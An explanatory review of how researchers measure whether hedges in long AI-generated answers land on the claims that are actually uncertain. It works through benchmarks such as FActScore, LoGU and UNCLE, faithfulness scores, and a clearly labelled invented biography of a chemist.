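# Whether hedges in long AI answers mark the specific claims that are uncertain

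## What does it mean for a hedge to mark an uncertain claim?

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", "may have" or "I am not sure when", that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also hedge. Their long answers, such as biographies and research reports, can mix true and false statements that sound equally confident. A reader who cannot check everything would want the hedges to be on the statements most likely to be wrong. Frequent hedging does not guarantee this, and a few well-placed hedges can be enough.

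### Hedges and their reach

Hedges differ in strength. For the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people scored sentences from 0 to 100 for the confidence their wording conveys. A sentence with "I'm positive that" scored between 85 and 95, and one with "if I recall correctly, it might have been" scored between 45 and 65. One statement with no marker of doubt or certainty scored between 70 and 85, so readers did not take it as completely certain. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define a claim's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, based only on the wording. Other researchers record only whether a claim carries a hedge.

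A hedge also applies to a particular part of a sentence. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had linguists mark up more than 20,000 sentences of biomedical text, noting the words that signal speculation or negation and the part of the sentence each word governs. That part is not always obvious. In "she was probably born in 1911 in Graz", the doubt may concern the year, the town or both, whereas "she was born in Graz, probably in 1911" limits it to the year. A targeted hedge attaches to one identifiable claim in this way. A blanket caveat warns about the whole answer, or a broad part of it, without singling out a claim. In *LoGU*, a paper on training models to express doubt in long answers, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define specific doubt fairly strictly. They count not knowing a person's birthday as specific, but consider being unsure about the person's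 "early life" too broad.

People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, mentions politeness and the wish to avoid the social consequences of being wrong. A model trained on human writing may well reproduce those habits. So a hedge is weak evidence that a claim is uncertain until someone has compared the two.

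### Why a long answer needs more than one statement of confidence

The answer to "When was Barack Obama born?" contains one claim, so one hedge can cover it. An answer to "Tell me about Barack Obama" can contain several. Yona and colleagues describe a hypothetical reply that states flatly that Obama is an American politician but hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Each of the two claims has its own decisiveness, so the reply as a whole can't be called confident or doubtful.

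A claim here is one piece of information that can be checked separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls this an atomic fact and defines it as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. The paper uses this unit because a longer sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed the two kinds. A typical biography had about eight sentences and 35 claims, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims.

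Claims near the end of an answer were also wrong more often than claims near the start, and ChatGPT's share of supported claims fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. Models have improved a great deal since, but a paragraph still contains many claims of unequal reliability, and a single statement of confidence averages over all of them. "I am 58% confident in this biography" would have been accurate for ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have helped a reader judge whether the date of birth was correct.

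A model that says nothing when in doubt can withhold useful information. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor reading a clinical note written by a model. If the model abstains, the doctor learns nothing. If the note gives condition A a 60% chance and names B and C as other possibilities, the doctor can weigh a treatment against those odds, even though the model didn't know the right diagnosis. Other claims in the note may deserve quite different levels of confidence, so the doctor needs a level for each claim.

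### An example: the chemist

Suppose that a user asks a model who the chemist Edda Korvin was. (Korvin is an invention, and so is the prize.) The model produces this:

> Edda Korvin was born in 1911 in Graz. She took her doctorate at the University of Vienna with a thesis on textile dyes. She later moved to Sweden and taught at a technical college. She studied the corrosion of copper. She wrote a textbook of electrochemistry and won the Halden Prize in 1958.

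The answer makes ten claims, counting the prize and its year separately. Seven are right. The birth year, the doctoral university and the year of the prize are wrong.

Version A leaves the text as it stands and adds a closing line: "Some details in this answer may be inaccurate."

Version B hedges every claim. It begins, "Edda Korvin was probably born in 1911, I think in Graz. She seems to have taken her doctorate at the University of Vienna, perhaps with a thesis on textile dyes."

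Version C hedges three claims:

> Edda Korvin was born in Graz, probably in 1911. She took her doctorate, I think at the University of Vienna, with a thesis on textile dyes. She later moved to Sweden and taught at a technical college. She researched the corrosion of copper and may have written an electrochemistry textbook. She won the Halden Prize in 1958.

| Claim | Right or wrong | Version A | Version B | Version C |
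|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1911 | Wrong (1913) | no hedge | hedge | hedge |
| Born in Graz | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
| Doctorate from Vienna | Wrong (Zurich) | no hedge | hedge | hedge |
| Thesis on textile dyes | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
| Moved to Sweden | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
| Taught at a technical college | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
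| Research on copper corrosion | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
| Wrote a textbook | Right | no hedge | hedge | hedge |
| Won the Halden Prize | Right | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |
| Prize came in 1958 | Wrong (1961) | no hedge | hedge | no hedge |

The closing line of version A is true, but it leaves the reader with ten claims to check, as does version B despite its caution. The hedges in version C point the reader to three claims, two of which are errors. The third, about the textbook, is correct, so the time spent checking it is wasted. The reader also misses the error in the year of the prize, which version C doesn't hedge. There are several ways to score these hits and misses, but simply counting hedges is not a good one, because it would rank version B as the most careful answer.

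### What makes a claim doubtful

In the table, a claim deserves a hedge if it is false. In practice, "false" usually means that a chosen source does not support the claim. Min and colleagues say explicitly that they measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim, reasoning that sources can conflict and that readers trust particular ones. Their method also gives every claim equal weight, so Korvin's birth year counts as much as her field of research.

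Uncertainty can also be defined by whether the model knows the fact. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for expressions of doubt in long answers, turns each point that the answer should cover into a short question and puts it to the model five times, with random variation in the replies. If none of the five replies is right, the fact counts as unknown, and a good answer should express doubt about it. This test is lenient, since a single lucky reply makes a fact count as known. The same group's earlier test, in LoGU, relies on the model's answer to one short question about each claim.

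A model that knows a fact often states it correctly, but it can still get it wrong. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such cases in three small models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different wording around them. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models made such errors on roughly 4% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, question set and wording.

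The remaining standard is the model's confidence, which can be measured without checking any facts about the outside world. Yona and colleagues measured it by asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the original. Confidence is 1 if none did and 0.5 if half did. By this standard, a hedge is in the right place when the wording is as decisive as the model is confident, a property they call faithfulness.

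The yardsticks can give different results for the same claim, as Korvin's doctorate shows. Suppose an old encyclopedia mistakenly placed her at the University of Vienna, many websites copied the entry, and the model learned from them. Asked 20 times, it answers "Vienna" every time. The claim is false, so by the yardstick of truth it needs a hedge. It also needs one by the yardstick of knowledge, because the model would not answer "Zurich" to any of five short questions and the fact therefore counts as unknown. But the model's confidence is as high as it can be, so by the yardstick of confidence the flat statement in version A is right and the "I think" in version C is a fault.

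Yona and colleagues defend that last verdict, which may seem perverse, with a similar thought experiment. A model trained on conspiracy material may be very confident of a falsehood, and hedging it would then misrepresent the model's own state. They also make the practical argument that a model can, in principle, access its own uncertainty, whereas hedging by truth requires it to tell its true statements from its false ones, which it may be least able to do where hedges matter most. In a later paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them.

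The argument is good as a standard for models, but it helps readers less, because they will believe the claim about Vienna whether or not the wording matched the model's internal state. The same hedges can do well when judged by one standard and badly when judged by another. Testing whether hedges protect readers from errors means comparing them with the truth of the claims, while testing whether they reflect the model's uncertainty means comparing them with its confidence.

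Confident errors are common enough for the difference to matter. Simhi and colleagues sort errors into four kinds, by whether the model had the knowledge and whether it was certain. They call a confident error made without the knowledge, like the Vienna claim, an "uninformed guess". They counted a different kind, confident errors on facts the model did know, which made up between 9% and 43% of all errors on known facts. The share varied with the model, the questions and how they measured certainty. They set a high bar for "certain" so as not to inflate the count.

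The standards can also give different results for a true claim. Suppose the model correctly writes "Graz" but names some other town in 9 of 20 further tries. Judged by truth, the claim needs no hedge. The UNCLE test gives the same result if at least one of its five tries yields Graz. Judged by confidence, the claim does need a hedge, because the model named Graz in only 11 of 20 tries, or 0.55.

### Calibration and discrimination

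Some answers attach probabilities to their claims. These are calibrated if they match how often the claims are right, so 70% of all claims marked "70% likely" should be true. If each of the ten claims in the Korvin biography were marked "70% likely" and seven were right, the answer would be perfectly calibrated. The reader would learn that about three claims are wrong but, as with version A's closing line, would get no help finding them.

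Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy for every answer. A constant confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right claims from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant 70% therefore scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

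Discrimination can also exist without calibration. If Korvin's seven right claims were marked "99% likely" and the three wrong ones "90% likely", every right claim would rank above every wrong one, so AUROC would be 1, yet the numbers would average 96% for an answer that is 70% right. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives two small examples, one in each direction, to show that neither quality implies the other. A reader who noticed that "90%" was the lowest figure would check three claims and find all three errors. A reader who took the figure at face value and relied on the Vienna doctorate would be badly misled. Discrimination is enough for deciding which claims to check, but the numbers must also be calibrated if readers use them to decide how much to rely on a claim.

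Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of what researchers report for real models. When they withheld the least confident answers until wrong ones made up only 5% of the total, they also lost 52% of the right answers. If the model hedged those answers instead of withholding them, about half of its correct claims would carry hedges, and the text would start to resemble version B.

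Researchers can score words as a confidence signal in the same way they score numbers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, in May 2026. They asked each question once in full and once with a key reference removed, and did not ask the models to state their confidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so a hedge did carry some information. But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. These were short answers to single questions, so a hedge could hardly apply to anything but the answer itself.

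## How do researchers measure which claims the hedges fall on?

Researchers split a long answer into claims, match each hedge to the claim it covers, label each claim as doubtful or sound, and count how often hedges and doubtful claims coincide. The counting is easy, but the choices made in the earlier steps matter more and can make the same text look fully hedged or not hedged at all.

### Splitting an answer without losing its hedges

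The splitting step comes from fact-checking. In FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues, a language model splits the answer into claims, a search program retrieves Wikipedia passages about each claim, and a language model judges whether the passages support it. Min and colleagues built the method to find errors, and it has no obvious way to handle hedges. Suppose an answer says "She was probably born in 1911" and Wikipedia gives 1913. If the splitter returns "She was born in 1911", the hedge is lost and the claim is marked wrong as if it had been stated with certainty. If the splitter keeps "probably", it is unclear whether the 1913 date refutes the claim. In the UNCLE paper, Yang and colleagues point out that studies of factuality in long answers, including FActScore, do not examine whether the answers express uncertainty or whether they do so accurately.

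Researchers match hedges to claims in several ways. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues sort claims into supported, refuted and hedged, so a hedged claim never counts as an error. Yona and colleagues use a judge model that extracts each assertion without its hedge and, in the same step, scores how decisively the answer stated it. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) use one prompt to extract the assertions and a second to score each one, which works only if the hedge is still visible at the second step. In UNCLE, GPT-4o reads the whole paragraph, without splitting it into claims, alongside a list of questions and reports whether the statement relevant to each question contains a hedge.

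### Testing whether the model knows the fact

Some hedges, such as "I am not sure when she was born", state no fact that could be checked against an encyclopedia. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues instead ask the model that wrote the answer a short question. For a claim that a company was founded in 1996, they ask when the company was founded. If the model gets it wrong, they count the hedge as justified. They exclude hedges that GPT-4o classifies as too general, so ten vague warnings would not lower the score of an answer that also had one good specific hedge.

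LoGU reports the average number of false unhedged claims per answer, not a score for hedge coverage. A model can lower that number by saying less. Comparing models is also awkward when their answers make different claims. When asked about *The Godfather*, one model may write about the plot and another about the awards, and either may hedge on a detail that hardly matters.

For UNCLE, the same group therefore fixed the list of facts in advance. They took about 1,000 subjects (people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases) from Wikidata, a public database, and chose frequently recorded properties as the "aspects" an answer must cover. For the film *V for Vendetta*, for example, the aspects are its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each aspect has its own short question and reference answer, such as 132 minutes for the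 running time. The benchmark has about 4,000 requests for paragraphs and more than 20,000 short questions.

The test then runs as follows:

1. The model answers each short question five times, which sorts the facts into known and unknown as described earlier.
2. The model writes the paragraph. The request names the aspects and adds, "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about."
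3. GPT-4o compares the paragraph with the reference answers and labels each aspect correct, incorrect or uncertain.
4. The researchers cross-tabulate these labels with the results of the first step.

The labelling rules affect the scores. A hedged aspect counts as "uncertain" even if the paragraph goes on to give the right answer. A partial answer counts as correct if it adds nothing false. An aspect the paragraph never mentions counts as incorrect, so leaving out a birth year is scored the same as getting it wrong, although a reader would usually prefer the omission. Claims outside the list are not scored, so a false remark about the film's plot would go unnoticed.

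Reference answers can also leave out correct answers. The only distribution format listed for *V for Vendetta* is video on demand. If a model answered "DVD" five times, it would be right, but the test might record the fact as unknown.

Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 100 samples and found that GPT-4o mislabelled 5% of the long answers and 3% of the short ones. Most errors involved partly correct answers or numbers with many digits, where GPT-4o confused "correct" with "incorrect". This is mildly reassuring about the hedge labels, but most of the models rarely hedged, so the 100 samples may have included only a few hedges to check.

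### The cross-table and its five scores

The cross-table has six cells. The letters a to f stand for the number of facts in each:

| | Correct, no hedge | Wrong or missing, no hedge | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | a | b | c |
| Unknown to the model | d | e | f |

UNCLE's five scores all come from these counts:

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Factual Accuracy (FA) | (a + d) / (a + b + d + e) | Share of unhedged facts that are correct |
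| Uncertain Accuracy (UA), or hedge precision | f / (c + f) | Share of hedged facts that the model does not know |
| Unknown to Uncertain Rate (UUR), or hedge coverage | f / (d + e + f) | Share of unknown facts that carry a hedge |
| Known to Correct Rate (KCR) | a / (a + b + c) | Share of known facts stated correctly without a hedge |
| Expression Accuracy (EA) | (a + f) / (a + b + c + d + e + f) | Share of all facts that are either known and correctly stated, or unknown and hedged |

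LoGU uses FA and UA in much the same sense but applies them to whatever claims the model makes. Cell d contains facts that the model missed in all five short questions but then stated correctly in the paragraph. EA counts this as a failure because the model should have hedged, even though the statement is true.

The Korvin biography from the previous section illustrates the scores. Its ten claims are the fixed list, and we assume that the model knows the seven facts it gets right and does not know the other three. Version C hedges the birth year, the doctoral university and the textbook, so it has six known facts stated correctly (a = 6), one known fact hedged (c = 1), one unknown fact stated wrongly (e = 1) and two unknown facts hedged (f = 2). The other cells are empty.

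Version B hedges everything. Version A has only its closing line, which a scorer can either ignore or apply to every claim.

| Score | A, closing line ignored | A, closing line applied to all claims | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA | 70% | undefined | undefined | 86% |
| UA (hedge precision) | undefined | 30% | 30% | 67% |
| UUR (hedge coverage) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| KCR | 100% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
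| EA | 70% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| False-hedge rate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Lift | undefined | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

If the one sentence at the end of version A counts as a hedge on every claim, hedge coverage rises from 0% to 100% and KCR falls from 100% to 0%. Under UNCLE's instructions it should not count, because GPT-4o looks for a hedge in the statement about each question. LoGU's rule against general hedges also excludes it. A scorer rating decisiveness might reasonably mark all ten claims down a little. Any figure for how much a model hedges therefore depends on how the study treated such sentences.

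A different weakness of EA is that a knowledgeable model can score high without hedging. If a model never hedges, its EA is just the share of all facts that it knows and states correctly. Version C flags two of the three errors, but its EA is only ten points higher than version A's when A's closing line is ignored.

The last row of the table, AUROC, is steadier, at 0.5 for version B and for version A under both readings of the closing line. AUROC works for a yes-or-no signal because ties count half, although Yang and colleagues say that it does not apply to UNCLE because a hedge is either there or not. For such a signal, it equals (1 + hedge coverage − false-hedge rate) / 2.

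### Why precision needs a comparison with chance

Version B has a hedge precision of 30% because 30% of its claims are doubtful. Hedges placed at random would also average 30%, however many there were. A precision of 60% would be good in this biography, but no better than chance in an answer where 60% of the claims are doubtful. Lift corrects for this by dividing precision by the share of claims that are doubtful. It is above 1 exactly when doubtful claims are hedged more often than sound ones.

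Results from LoGU show how much this can matter. When the prompt just asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, to express uncertainty, its hedge precision was 77% on biographies and 30% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. But without such a prompt, 61% of the model's claims in the biographies were wrong, compared with 14% in the LongFact answers. Dividing precision by these shares gives a lift of about 1.3 for the biographies and 2.2 for LongFact, which reverses the order. The comparison is rough because it uses false claims as a stand-in for facts that fail the short-question test.

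Small samples are another problem. Version C hedged three of the ten claims, including two of the three errors, but hedging three claims at random would do at least as well 18% of the time. Its lift of 2.2 would be meaningful only if a similar lift appeared across many biographies.

Researchers also need to measure coverage alongside precision. If a model hedged only one claim in a thousand and that hedge was warranted, its precision would be 100%, but its hedges would be almost useless for finding errors.

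### Recovering what UNCLE does not print

Lift and AUROC depend on the share of facts that each model knows and on the false-hedge rate. Yang and colleagues report neither figure, but we can calculate both from their published scores.

EA is an average of KCR and UUR, weighted by how many facts are known and unknown. If k is the known share, then

EA = k × KCR + (1 − k) × UUR

and solving for k gives

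k = (EA − UUR) / (KCR − UUR).

Unknown facts make up 1 − k of the total, so unknown facts with hedges make up (1 − k) × UUR. Hedge precision says what fraction of all hedged facts these are. For each unknown fact with a hedge there are therefore 1/UA − 1 known facts with one. Dividing by the known share turns this into the false-hedge rate:

false-hedge rate = (1 − k) × UUR × (1/UA − 1) / k.

Version C can be used to test the formulas. Its EA of 0.80, UUR of 0.667 and KCR of 0.857 give k = 0.70, which is correct because seven of the ten facts are known. The second formula gives 0.30 × 0.667 × 0.5 / 0.70 = 0.14, or one false hedge among seven known facts.

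The formula for k, the known share, also fits the published figures fairly well. The five short questions determine what a model knows, so k should stay the same however the model later phrases its answers. The 14 sets of scores for Llama-3-8B cover long and short answers under various prompts and training methods. Twelve give a k between 61% and 62%, and the other two, both from a method in which the model revises its own draft, give 58% to 59%. For eight of the ten models in the main comparison, the values of k from long and short answers are within two percentage points of each other. They differ by five points for DeepSeek-Chat, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they are 75% from long answers and 87% from short ones.

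The false-hedge rates are less reliable. For the short answers of all four closed models, the recovered rate and KCR add up to more than 100% of the known facts, which is impossible. GPT-4's long-answer scores imply an FA of at least 79%, but the printed figure is 76.9%. Averaging each score separately over the five domains could produce such mismatches, because averages of ratios need not satisfy the formulas. The recovered rates are accurate enough to show whether hedges cluster strongly on unknown facts, but small differences between models mean little.

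### Comparing wording with confidence

All the scores so far treat a hedge as present or absent, so "almost certainly" counts the same as "this is only a guess". Yona and colleagues use two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim, the decisiveness of its wording and the model's intrinsic confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims.

In the Korvin biography, the supposed confidence levels were 0.55 for Graz as her birthplace and 1 for Vienna as her university. Version C states Graz flatly, which gives that claim a decisiveness of 1, and puts "I think" before Vienna, which might lower that claim's decisiveness to 0.6. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.45 and 0.40, so faithfulness on the two claims is 0.575. Version A states both flatly. If its closing line is ignored, its gaps are 0.45 and 0, and it scores 0.775, even though Vienna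 is wrong.

Yona and colleagues measured a model's confidence by repeating the question, which is easy when each answer makes one claim. But new versions of a biography will not contain the same claims in the same order. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled 20 complete new answers for comparison and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one supported a given claim from the original. Support counted as 1, lack of support as 0, and "not applicable" as 0.5. They used the average as the model's confidence in that claim.

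This allows scoring of answers with several claims, but a fact that the model rarely mentions can be scored as uncertain. Suppose that 4 of 20 new biographies mention Korvin's textbook and 16 don't. If the judge marks those 16 "not applicable" and each counts as half, confidence in the textbook is (4 + 8) / 20 = 0.6, even though no biography contradicted it. An unhedged statement about the textbook would then look overconfident.

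Decisiveness scores come from a judge model as well. Liu and colleagues inserted standard hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.21 for Yona and colleagues' original setup. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 in a similar test with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.63 on longer texts. Judge models have become good at rating single hedged sentences, but they still have more difficulty with longer passages that mix hedges and flat statements.

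### Why a middling hedge can score well

A model can score well on average faithfulness without ever hedging. If it never hedges, every decisiveness score is 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. A model that is 90% confident on average would score 0.9.

Yona and colleagues close this loophole with conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and compute the average faithfulness in each bin. They then average those values with equal weight, so confident answers don't dominate the score just because there are more of them.

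It is easy to work out what a model would score if it gave every claim the same decisiveness, d. With one claim per answer and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is the area between a horizontal line at d and the diagonal. That area consists of two triangles, of size d²/2 and (1 − d)²/2, so

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2.

Models that never adjust their wording to their confidence can still get different scores. One that always sounds certain (d = 1) scores 0.5, while one that attaches the same middling hedge to everything (d = 0.5) scores 0.75. A constant d of 0.7, roughly a "probably" on every claim, scores 0.71.

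Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline score both for always answering decisively and for answering with random decisiveness. Their 2026 paper describes 0.5 more generally as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. That description is too broad. Under the formula, a model scores 0.5 if it always sounds certain or if it switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. If its decisiveness varied at random over the whole range, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be one third and the score 0.67.

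The highest cMFG in the 2024 tests was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra with a prompt asking for hedges. That is well above the baseline of 0.5 but below what a model would score by using the same moderate hedge every time. The 2024 paper also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found only a weak correlation.

When answers contain several claims, the bins depend on the average confidence of the whole answer. A model that always sounds certain still scores 0.5. A model that hedges every claim to the same middling degree scores between 0.5 and 0.75, and scores lower when confidence varies more within each answer. This makes it somewhat harder to get a high cMFG score with blanket hedging, but a score of 0.6 or 0.7 still doesn't show that the hedges are on the right claims.

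A rank correlation can measure whether claims with higher confidence also have more decisive wording. If every claim has the same hedge, there is no order to correlate. Liu and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation alongside cMFG, but their published figures compare a model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets. A model that hedged everything on hard question sets and nothing on easy ones could score very well, even though its hedges wouldn't show which claims within an answer were uncertain. To measure where hedges fall, researchers have to compute the correlation across the claims within each answer.

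Rank correlation also has a weakness, because it ignores the size of the differences. If decisiveness rose in perfect order from 0.97 for the least confident claim to 1 for the most confident, the correlation would be 1, but few readers would notice any doubt. The two measures work best together, because the correlation tests the order of the claims and the gap tests how strongly the wording expresses that order.

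### When measures of confidence disagree

These methods also assume that a model's confidence in a claim is a definite quantity that a good instrument will find. Gani and colleagues tested this on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They split each chain into steps and measured confidence in three ways:

- DeepConf uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest next words.
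- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines word probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps.
- Sampling consistency restarts the model from the same point ten times and counts how many of the continuations agree with the original step.

The three confidence measures gave different results for the same text. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the wording of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, had an average decisiveness of 0.55. The model's average confidence was 0.61 by DeepConf, 0.70 by sampling and 0.82 by RCC. Its wording therefore roughly matched its confidence as measured by DeepConf, but was far too timid for its confidence as measured by RCC.

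The choice of measure also changed which model looked better. Averaged over five datasets, the smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, was more faithful than QwQ-32B by RCC (0.77 against 0.73) and by DeepConf (0.78 against 0.76), but slightly less faithful by sampling (0.66 against 0.67). Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty to put into words.

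Part of the disagreement probably comes from scale. DeepConf's raw values have no upper limit, so the researchers divided them by 8 and capped the result at 1. They chose 8 based on the range they saw in early experiments. Another divisor would have changed every gap between confidence and decisiveness but left most of the ranking intact. The rank correlations also differ widely, so scale cannot explain all of the disagreement. The test also scored reasoning steps, many of them plans or calculations, and the measures might agree better on plain factual claims in a finished answer.

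Gani and colleagues also changed cMFG to average only over the range of confidence that a model uses, because reasoning models use only part of the scale and leave some of the ten bins empty. This is fairer to a model whose confidence never drops below 0.6, but it gives even higher scores to blanket hedging. If confidence on single claims is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that states every claim with a decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.9, and one that states every claim with certainty scores 0.8.

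The choice of confidence measure can also bias the result. Liu and colleagues say they excluded other measures from their main experiments because these aligned poorly with decisiveness in early trials. Sampling is a reasonable choice for another reason, since it needs no access to a model's internals. But choosing the measure that agrees best with the wording makes the wording look more faithful than it might under another measure. UNCLE avoids this problem in its short questions by checking answers against a reference, but this gives only a yes or no, whereas confidence comes in degrees.

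## Do models hedge the claims they do not know?

Models mostly do not hedge the claims they do not know. Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on UNCLE, their benchmark with a fixed list of facts for each answer. They told every model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. In long answers, GPT-4 hedged 6% of the facts it did not know, and no other model hedged more. Half of the ten hedged fewer than 2%. In later studies that tested newer models on single questions, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but most wrong answers had no hedge.

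### Ten models and one list of facts

The published scores include the precision and coverage of the hedges, but not how often a model hedged facts it knew. The formulas from the previous section give that rate and the share of facts each model did not know. The figures below are for long answers. Precision and coverage come from the preprint of the paper that Yang and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, and the other three columns are calculated from the preprint's rounded scores.

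| Model | Facts unknown to the model | Unknown facts hedged (coverage) | Known facts hedged (false-hedge rate) | Hedge precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 32% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 8% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 26% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 29% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 41% | 1.1 |
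| Llama-3-70B | 23% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 47% | 1.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 27% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 37% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 58% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 32% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 44% | 1.4 |

Out of 1,000 facts, Llama-3-8B did not know 384 and hedged roughly 4 of them, along with roughly 6 of the 616 it knew. GPT-4 did not know 153 and hedged roughly 9 of them, but it also hedged roughly 57 of the 847 it knew. These counts include admissions of ignorance, because the labelling instructions treat a sentence such as "I have no information on where John Estes was born" as a hedge.

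Eight of the ten models have a lift above 1, meaning their hedges fell on unknown facts somewhat more often than they would have if placed at random. The difference is too small to help a reader much. When hedges are used as a yes-or-no signal that a fact is unknown to the model, their AUROC is between 0.49 and 0.51 for every model, which is practically chance.

GPT-4's 6.0% and 6.8% are best treated as a tie. Rounding changes its false-hedge rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, but averaging over subject areas adds a larger error. Claude's figures are less reliable because its long and short answers imply different shares of unknown facts. Using the 13% from its short answers, its false-hedge rate would be about 1.7% and its lift about 0.6, which is still worse than chance. Llama-3-70B has the best lift, but it hedged only about 0.5% of all facts, or around 90 of some 20,000.

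A missing hedge did not always mislead, because models sometimes got a fact right in the paragraph after missing it in all five short questions. Combining factual accuracy with the other scores shows that this happened with 5% to 25% of the unknown facts, depending on the model. (GPT-4's scores are too inconsistent to give a figure.) Models got 73% to 94% of unknown facts wrong or left them out, without hedging.

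### Too few hedges, or hedges in the wrong place?

Low coverage can have two causes. A model may hedge too rarely to cover many unknown facts, or it may hedge often enough but on the wrong facts. Dividing coverage by precision distinguishes the two, because it gives the coverage the model would have reached if all its hedges had been on unknown facts.

If Llama-3-8B had placed every hedge on a fact it did not know, it would have hedged 2.7% of its unknown facts instead of 1.1%. The same maximum is below 7% for the other five open models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. The main problem with these models was that they hardly hedged at all, despite being instructed to.

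GPT-4 mostly hedged facts it knew. It hedged about 7% of all facts and did not know 15%, so its hedges could have covered 43% of the unknown facts, but they covered only 6%. Claude had the same problem and also hedged too rarely. Its hedges could have covered at most 12% of the facts it did not know, and they covered 1%.

UNCLE's lenient test of knowledge may partly explain why a model's hedges tend to miss the facts it does not know. The test counts a fact as known even if the model gets it right only one time in five, so a hedge on that fact counts as false, although most readers would welcome the warning. The facts counted as unknown include consistent errors, like the one about Korvin's doctorate, and correct answers that the reference list leaves out. The model's own confidence gives it no reason to hedge either kind. If a strong model's unknown facts are mostly of these two kinds, its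 hedges could follow its confidence quite well and still score below chance. The published scores do not show whether this happened with GPT-4 and Claude, and it would not explain the results for the eight other models, which left nearly everything unhedged.

### Open and closed models

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that closed models hedge more often and open models hedge more accurately, but in the results section they write the reverse on both points. Their scores support the introduction. The four closed models hedged about 3% of all facts, compared with just under 2% for the six open ones, and average hedge precision was 21% for the closed models and 45% for the open ones.

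That 24-point gap makes the open models look much better at placing hedges than they were. The open models did not know 36% of the facts on average, and the closed models did not know 23%, so even hedges placed at random would have been 13 points more precise in the open group. This difference in knowledge accounts for a little over half of the gap.

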